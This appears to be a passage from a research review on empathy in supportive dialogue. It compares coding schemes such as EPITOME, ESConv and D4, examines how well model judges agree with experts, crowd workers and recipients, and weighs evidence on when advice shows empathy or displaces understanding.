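The schemes differ on parts of the reply to the sleepless patient: "It makes sense that you feel worn out. You have kept going, and that counts. You could see a doctor this week. I hope you feel better soon."

The opening sentence is the easiest to place. It counts as "acknowledging" in Welivita and Pu's scheme and as a strong "interpretation" in EPITOME, because it names a feeling the patient never stated. Under ESConv's definitions, "you feel worn out" is a "reflection of feelings", but "it makes sense" has no obvious category, because "affirmation and reassurance" covers a person's strengths and abilities. A PsyQA coder would have to decide whether "worn out" restates the patient's message or goes beyond it. Only the ten-tactic codebook requires coders to separate the validation from the paraphrase.

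"You have kept going, and that counts" is affirmation in ESConv, approval in PsyQA and probably empowerment among the ten tactics. Of the 15 intents, appreciating fits best, although Welivita and Pu had only about five examples of it. The sentence has no clear place in EPITOME because it doesn't name a feeling, either the writer's or the patient's, so a coder could label it a weak emotional reaction or ignore it.

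Every coding scheme except EPITOME has a category for the advice to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues treat replies that only give advice or facts as containing no empathy, as did the older scales they adapted. The full reply would probably score 1 for emotional reactions, 2 for interpretations and 0 for explorations, and deleting the advice wouldn't change any of these scores. "You could see a doctor this week" would score 0 on all three if sent alone, but a coder using D4's categories would record it as one of the four kinds of empathy. Both coders would be applying their schemes correctly, because the schemes differ on whether advice counts as empathy.

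The closing hope is the hardest move to match. Welivita and Pu start with the other person's situation. A hope is consoling if that person is in trouble and encouraging if things are going well, so "I hope you feel better soon" is consoling. Their wishing category is mostly for congratulations, birthdays and "good luck". But they also used the phrase "I wish you" to find more examples of wishing, so "I wish you a quick recovery" might get a different label from a hope that means the same thing.

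ESConv groups good wishes with pleasantries, while PsyQA counts them as emotional support, even though the two datasets share a theory and some authors. In ESConv, "hope you" is one of the phrases most typical of the "others" category, along with "welcome" and "thank". In PsyQA, the Chinese word for "wish" is typical of approval and reassurance, along with "hug" and "warm".

Blessings fall under several categories in the ten-tactic codebook. A hope that things get better counts as emotional expression, "Good luck!" as empowerment, and "Everything will be okay" as reappraisal. "God bless you" belonged to a spirituality category that the team dropped because it was too rare. D4's two versions of the blessing, the wish and the prediction, would therefore get different labels.

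SENSE-7 scores have to come from the patient, so an outsider cannot use it to code the reply. She might rate affective understanding highly and interest poorly, since the model asked her no questions. Relational continuity would probably not apply to a first exchange. Her rating for response appropriateness would depend on whether she wanted to be told to see a doctor, which an outsider cannot tell from the reply.

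### Whether questions count

None of D4's four categories covers questions, yet questioning is the most common of the 15 intents and the most common labelled strategy in ESConv. Welivita and Pu argue that questions show interest and keep listeners from jumping to conclusions. If the model had added "What keeps you awake?" to its reply, the question would have counted as another move under EPITOME, ESConv, the 15 intents and the ten tactics, but not under D4 or PsyQA.

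The omission makes sense in D4, where doctors constantly ask diagnostic questions and tag them by symptom. If every symptom question counted as empathic, the empathic share of the topics would rise from under a quarter to about 86% and would mostly measure how thoroughly the doctors had screened their patients. EPITOME's narrower rule, which covers only questions about feelings and experiences, helps somewhat. But it can still count diagnostic questions such as "How have you been sleeping?", which is about an experience and is also an item on a depression checklist.

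Evidence from customer service suggests that whether a question seems empathic depends on the setting. Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, used 16 intents that a researcher had identified by reading 100 support conversations. Raters then judged one utterance from each of about 2,000 conversations, both for its intents and for how empathic it would seem to the customer. Utterances that expressed sympathy scored 3.48 out of 5 for perceived sympathy, compared with 3.04 for the rest. Scores were about the same for utterances that asked for details (3.07) and those that didn't (3.08). Xu and Jiang note that a clarifying question may seem empathic from a therapist and neutral from a customer service agent, and that lists of intents are often specific to one domain. The raters were outsiders, so the customers may have felt differently.

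A consultation about depression shares features of both settings. A patient may hear a question about sleep as concern or as the next item on a form, depending on how the doctor asks it and what the doctor does with the answer. Coders who see only the question cannot tell how the patient heard it.

### Few broad categories or many narrow ones

Broad categories give researchers more examples of each move. Welivita and Pu had about 117 sentences for acknowledging but only 14 for advising and 5 for appreciating, too few to train a classifier well. When they labelled the rest of the dataset automatically, they kept the eight most frequent intents, which included suggesting but not advising, and classed the others as "neutral". In the automatically labelled data, "Maybe you should see a doctor" would therefore count as an empathic intent, while "Don't put off seeing a doctor" should be classed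 as neutral. Hopes that console were also hard to separate from hopes that encourage, because the team searched for extra examples of both with phrases such as "I hope" followed by "will", and the classifier read single sentences without the conversation that tells the two apart.

Broad categories lose detail about quality. D4's "understanding" category includes "I could understand your feelings", which a chatbot can send to anyone, and would also include "you feel worn out", which requires some attention to what the patient wrote. A researcher who wants to know whether a model followed the patient's story needs to count these separately. The ten tactics allow this, and EPITOME's distinction between weak and strong interpretations also does to some extent.

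Narrow labels seem safer than broad ones because researchers can merge them later, provided the narrow categories fit inside the broad ones. Splitting a broad label means reading everything again. For example, emotional expression in the ten-tactic list includes both "I'm so sorry" and "I hope things get better for you", so researchers couldn't count blessings from the labels alone and would have to go back to the phrases.

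More categories also give coders more boundaries to disagree about, though some are much clearer than others. The automatic tagger that Gueorguieva and colleagues used had an F1 of 0.91 for assistance, 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal. Offers of help tend to use recognizable words such as "I'm here for you". To identify reappraisal, a coder has to decide whether "this will pass" changes how the person sees the situation or just cheers them up.

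Every list also leaves something out. Gueorguieva and colleagues discarded gratitude, terms of endearment, spirituality and solidarity because they seldom appeared. More than 97% of the text in their first study still had at least one of the remaining tactics. But the human writers in that study came mainly from North America and Europe, and "Praying for you" may be much more common elsewhere. If so, researchers using the list there would miss a common way of offering support.

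Extra categories may add less to ratings than they appear to. Suh and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.961 for the turns to which all seven dimensions applied. This statistic measures how closely a set of ratings rise and fall together, and its usual maximum is 1. Users who rated a reply highly on one dimension nearly always rated it highly on the others, perhaps because the dimensions all reflect one underlying quality, or perhaps because users formed a general impression and repeated it seven times. Either way, a researcher probably learns little more from an average of the seven than from a single question. But in 8.4% of turns, users rated at least one dimension as poor and another as good, and for those turns the separate scores could help a developer find the fault.

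The right number of categories also depends on the purpose. Liu and colleagues wanted to steer a chatbot, and their eight labels were enough to help. They trained two versions of a small model on the same conversations, one with the labels, so that it chose a strategy before writing each message, and one without. In 100 comparisons, people judged the version with strategies better at comforting 54 times and the other version better 34 times, with 12 ties. A study of whether models repeat themselves needs finer labels, because two replies can both contain a move labelled "understanding" and have nothing else in common.

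*ESCoT* requires a new strategy to differ from the existing ones, make sense without a description, and be easy to identify from a few sentences. Blessing meets these conditions fairly well. None of the other lists has a matching category, and most readers would recognize "Hope you get well soon" as a good wish without training, though they might not recognize "You will get well soon" as one.

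## How are replies scored, and how far do the scores agree?

Studies use ordinary readers, trained coders, small classifiers and large language models to score replies. The scorers apply a list of moves or just answer a question such as "How empathic is this reply?" The choice of scorer matters, because scorers can agree well on whether a reply contains advice but disagree badly on whether it shows understanding.

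### Ratings and graded moves

When readers give each reply a single rating, they usually see it with the message it answers, and researchers average the ratings. This takes little work, but the average doesn't explain the ratings, so a developer whose chatbot averages 3.4 can't tell what to fix. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, reviewed how developers had tested 21 empathetic chatbots. They objected that a single score would hide the difference between a chatbot that conveys emotional empathy and one that conveys cognitive empathy.

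A multi-item scale has several questions about the same reply, each scored separately. The extra questions only help if a reader's answers to them differ. The Perceived Empathy scale, for example, has nine questions, including how far the reply would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted and cared for. When Kumar and colleagues had experts answer them, eight of the nine had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means the answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each of the eight.

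Coders who score by move use a codebook to grade a reply separately on each move. EPITOME, for example, uses grades of 0, 1 or 2. The resulting profile omits anything the codebook doesn't cover, and it doesn't record whether the person wanted the moves they got.

### Classifiers and model judges

Researchers build a trained classifier by adjusting a small language model until it reproduces the labels that people have given to thousands of replies. The classifier can then label new text very quickly, but it may have learned a shortcut. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues cite earlier work showing that classifiers trained on EPITOME's labels sometimes ignore the conversation and rely on phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". A chatbot might therefore score well for saying this to someone who has just announced a promotion.

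A model judge needs instructions instead of training. In their 2025 study of judges, Kumar and colleagues gave the model a description of empathic communication, three examples with experts' scores, and the conversation to score. The model returned a number for each question. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a similar judge that scores from 1 to 5. The team wrote five candidate prompts and chose one based on its agreement with human ratings.

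That check is worth making because small changes to a prompt can change the results a lot. *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024) used a LLaMA model, a fairly weak judge by current standards, to pick the more empathic of two replies to messages from prostate cancer patients, one by a physician and one by ChatGPT. The prompt included one of three worked examples. Judging the same replies each time, the model preferred ChatGPT's 72%, 90% or 76% of the time, depending on the example.

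### Choosing between two replies

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. There is no scale, so it doesn't matter if some judges are generous and others strict. Researchers usually turn the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength θᵢ:

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

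A program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded choices and converts them to Elo points, the units used in chess rankings. On this scale, a system 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

The ranking is only relative, so the top system may still write poor replies. A forced choice also creates a winner when two replies are equally good. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a paper on using models to edit healthcare messages, therefore adds a third option, that both replies are equally empathetic. The team reports that this made the model judge more consistent with human ratings.

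### Why word overlap is a poor measure

Twelve of the 21 chatbots in the review by Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues had been tested with BLEU or ROUGE. These measures count the words or short word sequences that a chatbot's reply shares with a reference reply, which a person wrote in answer to the same message. There are countless good ways to answer someone in distress, so this overlap is a poorer guide to quality here than it may be in translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to resemble each other.

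Suppose the reference is "It makes sense that you feel worn out." The reply "No wonder you're exhausted after a month like that" means nearly the same but shares no word pairs with it. "It makes no sense that you feel worn out" shares six of its eight word pairs with the reference, yet would probably hurt the patient. BERTScore, a newer measure, compares meanings and would score the first reply more fairly. But it still compares against one reference, so a good question scores badly if the reference offers reassurance. In the D4 experiments, supplying the right topic raised CPT's BLEU-2 score. This showed that its replies had become more like the actors' replies, but not that they had become more empathic.

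### Experts, crowd workers and models on the same conversations

The most detailed comparison of scorers is the 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues. They took 50 conversations from each of four English-language collections and used each collection's own questions, 21 in all.

- **Empathetic Dialogues**, the everyday chats behind the list of 15 intents, has three questions.
- **EPITOME** has replies to mental health posts on Reddit, with three questions.
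- **Perceived Empathy** has written replies to people who had recorded an account of a complex personal situation, with nine questions.
- **Lend an Ear** has longer live chats about a problem at work, with six questions.

Three communication experts, who co-wrote the paper, independently answered every question. Crowd workers had already answered the same questions, and three models answered them too. The main analysis used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, varied widely across the 21 questions. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts.

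| Question (collection) | Expert with expert | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
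| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Experts agreed well about advice and questions, which are easy to identify in the text. They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding or validated a feeling. This is a problem for research on empathy, because understanding is what most people would call empathy, and it is also the first of D4's four categories.

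The model seems to do better than the experts on some of the hardest questions, such as interpretations, partly because the two columns make different comparisons. The first compares individual experts with each other, while the second compares the model with the median of all three, which is less affected by any one expert's habits. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which also compares model judges with clinically trained raters, warns against reading such figures as showing that the model is the better judge.

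The model's lowest kappa, 0.17, is for dismissing emotions. Kappa tends to be low for rare events, and dismissals may have been rare, but the experts read the same conversations and reached 0.49. Someone using such a judge to monitor a chatbot would particularly want it to catch dismissals.

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter told a person with a work problem, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, while the others took it as validation, encouragement to say more, or a show of understanding.

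The experts had little training on the questions, so their agreement is probably lower than it could be. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), a model and trained lay annotators scored 50 utterances for interpretation. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) was 0.75, the highest of four empathy dimensions. The texts and the statistic were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people can score interpretation fairly consistently after practising with good instructions.

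Kumar and colleagues also show that F1 can vary widely even when the underlying scores stay the same. To calculate a two-class F1 from a seven-point scale, researchers have to pick a cut-off between "yes" and "no". For one question, the F1 between expert and crowd scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.95, depending on the cut-off.

People wrote all the supportive replies in the 200 conversations, so the study also did not test how well a model judges replies written by models, which is what most developers use model judges for.

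### Clinicians and four model judges

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) did include replies by models. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has 1,000 one-turn mental health conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies by different models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four model judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, giving 70,000 scores per judge. Guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety form a cognitive score, and empathy, helpfulness and understanding form an affective score. The analysis left out scores that a model judge gave to replies from its own model family.

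The team calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation. Consistency is high if the differences between the judge's scores match the differences between the experts' scores, even if the judge's scores are all higher. Absolute agreement is high only if the scores themselves also match. A judge that added 0.8 to every expert score would have a perfect consistency of 1 but a lower absolute agreement.

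| Quality | Consistency, four judges | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges appear to rank empathy well but score it too generously. The ranking result is less impressive than it looks because the team averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating the correlations. Each correlation is therefore based on nine averages and is highly uncertain. For GPT-4o's consistency on empathy, the estimate is 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.89.

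Averaging also removes most of the disagreement about individual replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows this for other qualities, such as deference and guardedness. Human raters' and model judges' scores for single samples of text correlated at 0.14 to 0.60, and the correlation rose substantially when the researchers averaged each model's scores across samples.

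Badawi and colleagues suggest that calibration could correct a steady bias, for example by subtracting 0.8 from every score. For empathy, the four judges in their study have mean squared errors between 1.12 and 1.39. Subtracting the square of each judge's average bias leaves between 0.72 and 0.82, which has a square root of 0.85 to 0.90. So even after the correction, a judge's score for a single reply would typically differ from the expert's by nearly a full point on a five-point scale. Such a judge may be good enough to compare nine models over a thousand conversations, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular reply was empathic.

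The poor results for safety may be due to the models' close scores rather than to poor judgement. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, while their guidance scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. When models are nearly tied, small errors can change their ranking.

A generous judge can also give so many replies the top score that it can't separate the better ones from the worse. *EmplifAI* (2026) introduces a set of Japanese medical dialogues and compares a Gemini judge with crowd workers on 100 generated dialogues. For one of OpenAI's models, the judge's average for general empathy was 5 out of 5 and the crowd workers' was 4.03. For most of the other models, where the judge's scores had more room to vary, they had a moderate or strong correlation with the human scores.

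These results are consistent with *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review that found 13 studies reporting correlations between model judges and experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low ones were mostly in open-ended counselling and in clinical texts scored on several dimensions.

### Predicting how users felt

Experts and crowd workers rate conversations they took no part in. Suh and colleagues had ratings from the users themselves, so they could test whether a model judge predicts what the user felt. They gave GPT-4o each of 672 full conversations, along with definitions of their seven dimensions and a guide to the five-point scale. The target was the average of the user's own ratings over all dimensions and turns.

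The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.369 over ten runs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. After rounding, the model chose the right level 48.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but because users were mostly content, a program that always answered "very good" would be right 47% of the time. The model was within one level of the actual score in 96% of conversations. A program that always answered "good" would have been within one level in 97%, because users rated only 20 of the 672 conversations below neutral.

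The correlation shows that the model detected some of what users wanted, and a better judge might detect more. But some of what they wanted never appeared in the text. One participant marked replies down for not including videos without ever having asked for any, so no reader of the transcript could have known to expect them. Averaging the turns may also have made the target less accurate, because one poor turn can greatly lower a user's overall rating.

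Kumar and colleagues have similar evidence about human onlookers. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, they also had ratings from the people who received the replies. The experts' median agreement with these recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowd workers. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as judging almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. That holds if experts are the standard, but the non-experts agreed more closely than the experts with the recipients' own ratings. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both have given polite, inflated scores, which would raise their kappa without any deeper agreement. This is plausible, but the data can't rule out that the experts missed something.

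### HEART and the replies people preferred

*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark that compares replies by people and models. It uses 280 difficult moments from ESConv, the collection of emotional support chats, and 20 more that a model rewrote so that the person seeking help became angry or resistant. For each one, three people from a pool of 12 wrote the supporter's next message, and so did a range of models from 2025. Human raters then chose between two replies at a time without knowing who had written them. The raters had no rubric, but the model judges got one with five dimensions, such as whether a reply acknowledges feelings and whether it responds to the details of the situation.

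Over 1,125 comparisons, the model judges agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time, and the human raters agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. If the models and the human raters both picked each side equally often, 78.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57. When the human raters had no clear consensus, agreement between models and humans fell to 61.3%.

Human raters preferred the model's reply to the person's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and the rest counted as ties. But people were better at reframing a problem, changing their tone, and naming tension, for instance by acknowledging that the other person was frustrated or mistrustful. In the 20 hostile conversations, people more often set boundaries, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations. Models that had beaten the average person on the ordinary conversations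 only matched the average person on these. Twenty conversations is a small sample, and the team calls this part exploratory.

People also spread their replies more evenly over 15 support strategies than the models did. The gap between the most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the four model families (Llama, Gemini, GPT and Claude).

The instructions may explain part of this difference, because the team told the models to acknowledge feelings and told the people to sound natural and respect boundaries. Several members of the team work at Hippocratic AI, whose own model, Polaris 4.0, came second in the ranking.

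### Agreement and shared taste

High agreement between judges is good evidence of validity only if their scores are independent and based on the right things, and neither is certain. In *HEART*, the model judges agreed with each other 85.9% of the time, more than they agreed with people or people agreed with each other. When they differed from the human raters, they tended to favour warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." Models learn from similar text and similar human feedback, so agreement among three of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated judges.

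*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) examines whether a high score from its judge, a Claude model with a nine-part rubric, reflected better support or just the judge's taste in style. Four other models gave 50 of the conversations an overall empathy score without the rubric, and the rank correlation with the judge's scores was 0.748. The judge's scores are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model or one rubric. But all the raters were models, so a taste shared by models would produce the same result.

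Some evidence suggests that human raters and model judges agree on more than style. The HEART team sorted the reasons each gave into themes, such as naming the feeling or offering a practical next step, and adjusted for the length and position of the replies. When people and models chose the same winner, their themes matched in 68% of cases, although the people had never seen the rubric. This evidence is limited because a model's written explanation may not describe what determined its choice.

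Kumar and colleagues argue instead that there is no correct empathy score independent of the experts' judgements, so a model can fairly be expected to agree with experts only as well as they agree with each other. It would be unreasonable, for instance, to reject a model judge for reaching 0.27 on fluency when the experts reached 0.28. If experts can't agree on a question, the question needs rewriting, and a model shouldn't be blamed for failing it. Expert agreement is a good way to find out which questions are usable.

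The experts' agreement with one another is weaker evidence that their scores are valid, because experts can share a taste. The three experts had similar professional backgrounds, and one had trained with another. Their low agreement with the people who received the replies suggests that they rewarded at least some things recipients did not notice. Recipients don't provide a simple standard either. In *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions*, three men who had had prostate surgery each chose the more empathic of two replies to each of 70 patient messages. Their kappa was −0.15, which means they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

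### Repetition that single replies hide

Most of these methods score one reply at a time. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that answers all good news with "I'm happy to hear that" and all bad news with "I'm sorry to hear that". If each rater saw only one of its replies, they would see a fluent, relevant and apparently empathic sentence. The chatbot would score highly, and the raters would agree with each other. Someone would have to talk to it for a few minutes to find out that it has only two responses.

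Some real chatbots of the time were not much better. The team gave nine of them, published between 2019 and 2022, the same 5,255 prompts from Empathetic Dialogues. A program then replaced repeated word sequences with placeholders until no sequence occurred twice, and counted the distinct templates that remained. The human replies produced 5,201 templates. Four of the chatbots produced about 1,000 or fewer, and the lowest count was 795. These chatbots were far smaller than current models, so their counts don't describe current models, but the scoring method has the same flaw whatever model it is applied to.

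Pairwise comparison can also miss repetition across a model's replies. HEART's raters saw a conversation of several turns, but the earlier supporter messages came from the original chat, and each model added only one message. MentalAlign-70k has a single turn per conversation. A model that told the sleepless patient "It makes sense that you feel worn out" in five consecutive replies could do well on both.

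A judge who scores a whole conversation, such as a Lend an Ear chat (median 13 turns), can at least notice repetition, but the wording of the question still matters. A judge asked to what extent the supporter validated their partner's emotions might well score five identical validations higher than one.

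## When does advice show empathy, and when does it displace understanding?

Researchers disagree about whether advice belongs in an empathic reply. Yao and colleagues count suggestions as empathy, and Gueorguieva and colleagues count advice as a sign of concern. But Kumar and colleagues deducted points for unsolicited advice in their coaching experiment. Research on how people support one another offers arguments for both sides.

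### The case for and against advice

One argument against advice is that it can imply something the helper didn't mean. Kumar and colleagues instructed their model coach to explain that unrequested advice can seem impolite because it suggests that the adviser knows better, and that advice is hard to take in while someone is still upset. They cite marketing research on reactance, in which people resist recommendations they didn't ask for. They write that advice often comes from a sincere desire to help, but they consider it a less effective way of expressing that desire.

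The main argument for advice is that some problems can be solved. Wang and Juan (2026), in *Expecting Empathy*, summarise optimal matching theory, which holds that support works best when it suits the problem. Practical help does the most good when the person can change the situation, and comfort matters more when they can't. According to this theory, "You could ask your manager for feedback" might help someone who has missed a promotion, but no similar suggestion could change the situation of someone whose father has died. Wang and Juan also cite research in which people viewed advice more favourably when it came after an acknowledgement of their feelings.

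These positions are closer than the scores suggest. The coach allowed advice once the other person had agreed to hear it, and the research on acknowledgement doesn't recommend opening with a list of tips. The disagreement is over useful, kindly worded advice that nobody requested.

Some evidence suggests that readers see practical help as empathy. Bouchard and colleagues used two genetic counselling scenarios, one of which involved a patient with Fabry disease, a genetic condition that causes episodes of extreme pain. The most popular reply said sorry and offered to help the patient find a physician or a pain management group. Of the 86 women who chose it, 57 mentioned the help when explaining their choice, although they had been asked which reply best conveyed understanding. In the other scenario, where a mother remembered a doctor's alarmed reaction to her newborn's cleft lip, only one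 woman gave problem solving as a reason for her choice.

This contrast fits optimal matching theory, since nobody can change what the doctor said. But none of the five replies to the mother offered practical help, so the women had little chance to choose it. The popular reply to the Fabry patient was an offer of the counsellor's own help, which is less presumptuous than telling her what to do, and the ten-tactic codebook would class it mainly as assistance.

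### The Lend an Ear experiment

Lend an Ear, an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, tested whether people could learn to respond with more understanding and less advice. Each of the 968 participants had three four-minute text conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone who had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, learned of a mother's cancer or lost a father. The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Between conversations, one group got no guidance, one watched two short videos by a communication expert, one got personal feedback from a language-model coach, and one got both the videos and the feedback.

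GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six behaviours. The total subtracts three faults from three merits:

Total = (encouraging elaboration + validating emotions + demonstrating understanding) − (unsolicited advice + self-oriented responding + dismissing emotions)

The total can range from −12 to 12, and participants' first conversations covered nearly the whole range. All six behaviours have equal weight, so one extra point for advice cancels one extra point for validation. Equal weights are convenient, but an unwanted tip is probably less harmful than dismissing someone's grief.

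The table shows how much each group changed after its first conversation compared with the group that got no guidance. Changes are in standard deviations of the scores for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Videos | Model coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.56 |
| Validating emotions | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Demonstrating understanding | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.58 |
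| Unsolicited advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Self-oriented responding | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.22 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Dismissing emotions | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

The videos reduced advice about as much as the coach did, although they total only 92 seconds and never mention advice. In one, the expert tells viewers to stop trying to change how a friend feels. In the other, the expert lists things to say, such as "I'm here to talk." But the videos raised validation only half as much as the coach did. Once people hear that fixing the problem isn't the goal, they may find it easier to drop advice than to learn what to write instead.

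The coach raised the total by an average of 0.98 standard deviations, or about 2.9 points, but gains varied a lot from person to person. Only 21.6% of the people who had the coach alone improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without guidance.

These gains show that people learned what the coach taught, which isn't quite the same as becoming better at support. The team used the same framework to write the coach's instructions and to score the conversations, and GPT-4o did both the coaching and the scoring. About a quarter of the sentences in the coach's feedback discouraged giving advice, so advice scores were likely to fall if participants paid attention, whether or not advice had been doing any harm.

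### What the preference test showed

Kumar and colleagues ran a second experiment to check the scores against human opinion. They showed 150 people ten pairs of conversations each and asked which conversation in each pair would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. Both conversations in a pair were about the same trouble. When the totals differed by one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. That rose to 73% when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten.

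This is good evidence that the total reflects something ordinary readers recognise. It is weaker evidence that coaching helps, because the test compared high-scoring conversations with low-scoring ones, not the same people before and after coaching. The team estimates that a reader would prefer a coached participant's later conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their own fitted curve suggests nearer 60% for a gap of 2.9 points.

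The test also can't show that readers disliked the advice. None of the six behaviours had a score gap that predicted, on its own, when readers would agree with the model's scores. Readers may have chosen the higher-scoring conversations because they had more validation, and not cared about the advice. The wording of the question matters too, because a reader who asks which conversation would make someone feel heard may choose differently from one who asks which would leave the person better off.

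The biggest limitation is that the people in trouble were simulated, and the team wrote them to want understanding rather than advice. Each background story mentions friends' well-meant encouragement, then explains that the person really needs someone to acknowledge the pain. The experiment therefore helps show how to respond to someone who wants to be heard, but not how many people in trouble want that or how many would also like a suggestion.

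### Sorting sentences into "misattuned"

The same problem affects the experiment's taxonomy. Kumar and colleagues split participants' messages into 29,520 sentences. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds recurring patterns, to group the sentences into 128 themes for personal troubles and 128 for workplace troubles. A model described each theme, and three of the researchers sorted the themes into four categories. Affective empathy accounted for 25% of messages, cognitive empathy for 27%, motivational empathy for 26% and a "misattuned" category for 22%. The misattuned category includes advice, dismissals and talk about oneself. In a random sample of the human conversations, advice made up about four-fifths of it.

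The researchers sorted themes instead of individual sentences, so a sentence could count as misattuned even if it suited the conversation well. Some of the distinctions between themes are also fine. Encouraging someone to take care of themselves is misattuned, while encouraging them to be kind to themselves is motivational empathy. Saying that something will take time counts as dismissing emotions, but saying that things will improve with time counts as reassurance. A helper could easily write both sentences in either pair with the same intention.

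One of the team's examples shows the difficulty. A participant was talking to the character whose mother had cancer. The character was torn about leaving her job in New York and wrote that it was hard to know the right decision. The participant told her to take a leave of absence, visit her mother and find out the treatment plan. She answered that this might be a good idea, then returned to her fear of not doing enough. The team presents the conversation as a "before" picture, and the participant could have been warmer. But the character had a decision to make, and the suggestion seems to have helped her think about it.

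### People who have to decide something

Wang and Juan studied this situation, which they call decision support under stress. They collected 28,239 posts from three Reddit forums about careers, business and personal finance, each with its top-ranked reply. A program labeled posts as task-focused if they contained phrases such as "should I", as emotional disclosures if they contained phrases such as "I'm overwhelmed", and as decisions under stress if they contained both. In one paraphrased example, someone choosing between a dull, stable job and an exciting, risky one can't sleep because their family depends on the income.

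A Claude model then scored each reply's empathy from 0 (none) to 3 (sustained over several sentences). It also estimated how much of the reply was information, advice or problem-solving.

| Type of post | Pairs | Average empathy score | Replies scored 0 | Practical share of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-focused | 19,525 | 0.24 | 77.6% | 88% |
| Decision under stress | 3,442 | 0.47 | 61.1% | 83% |
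| Emotional disclosure | 5,272 | 0.48 | 60.9% | 77% |

People facing a stressful decision got about as much empathy as people who only described their feelings, and the replies they received were more practical. Wang and Juan take this as a human baseline for how much empathy an AI system should show. The pattern supports the idea that advice and empathy can go together, but the amounts of empathy are small. By this measure, three in five of the people facing a stressful decision got a top-ranked reply with no empathy. Even people who disclosed feelings without asking a question got replies that were about three-quarters practical. That looks more like the habit of an advice forum than a careful response to what each person needed.

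The definition of empathy also matters here. Wang and Juan recorded the form of empathy separately from its depth, and included "behavioural" empathy, or offering concrete help. This was the most common form in replies about stressful decisions, at 36.6%. Of these replies, 61.1% scored 0 for depth but only 48.5% had no form of empathy, so at least one in eight counted as empathic by form but not by depth. Those replies most likely offered help without mentioning feelings, and the other taxonomies disagree about the same kind of reply.

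We can't tell from a reply's popularity how much empathy was right. Among replies to stressful decisions, the highest-voted quarter averaged 0.37 for empathy and the lowest-voted quarter averaged 0.50. But the correlation between votes and empathy was only −0.075, and across all the posts it became slightly positive once the researchers controlled for length, type of post and forum. The votes also came from other readers, who didn't have to make the decision. A simpler keyword-based scorer ranked the three types in the same order, but its scores for individual replies correlated with the model's at only 0.23, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single score.

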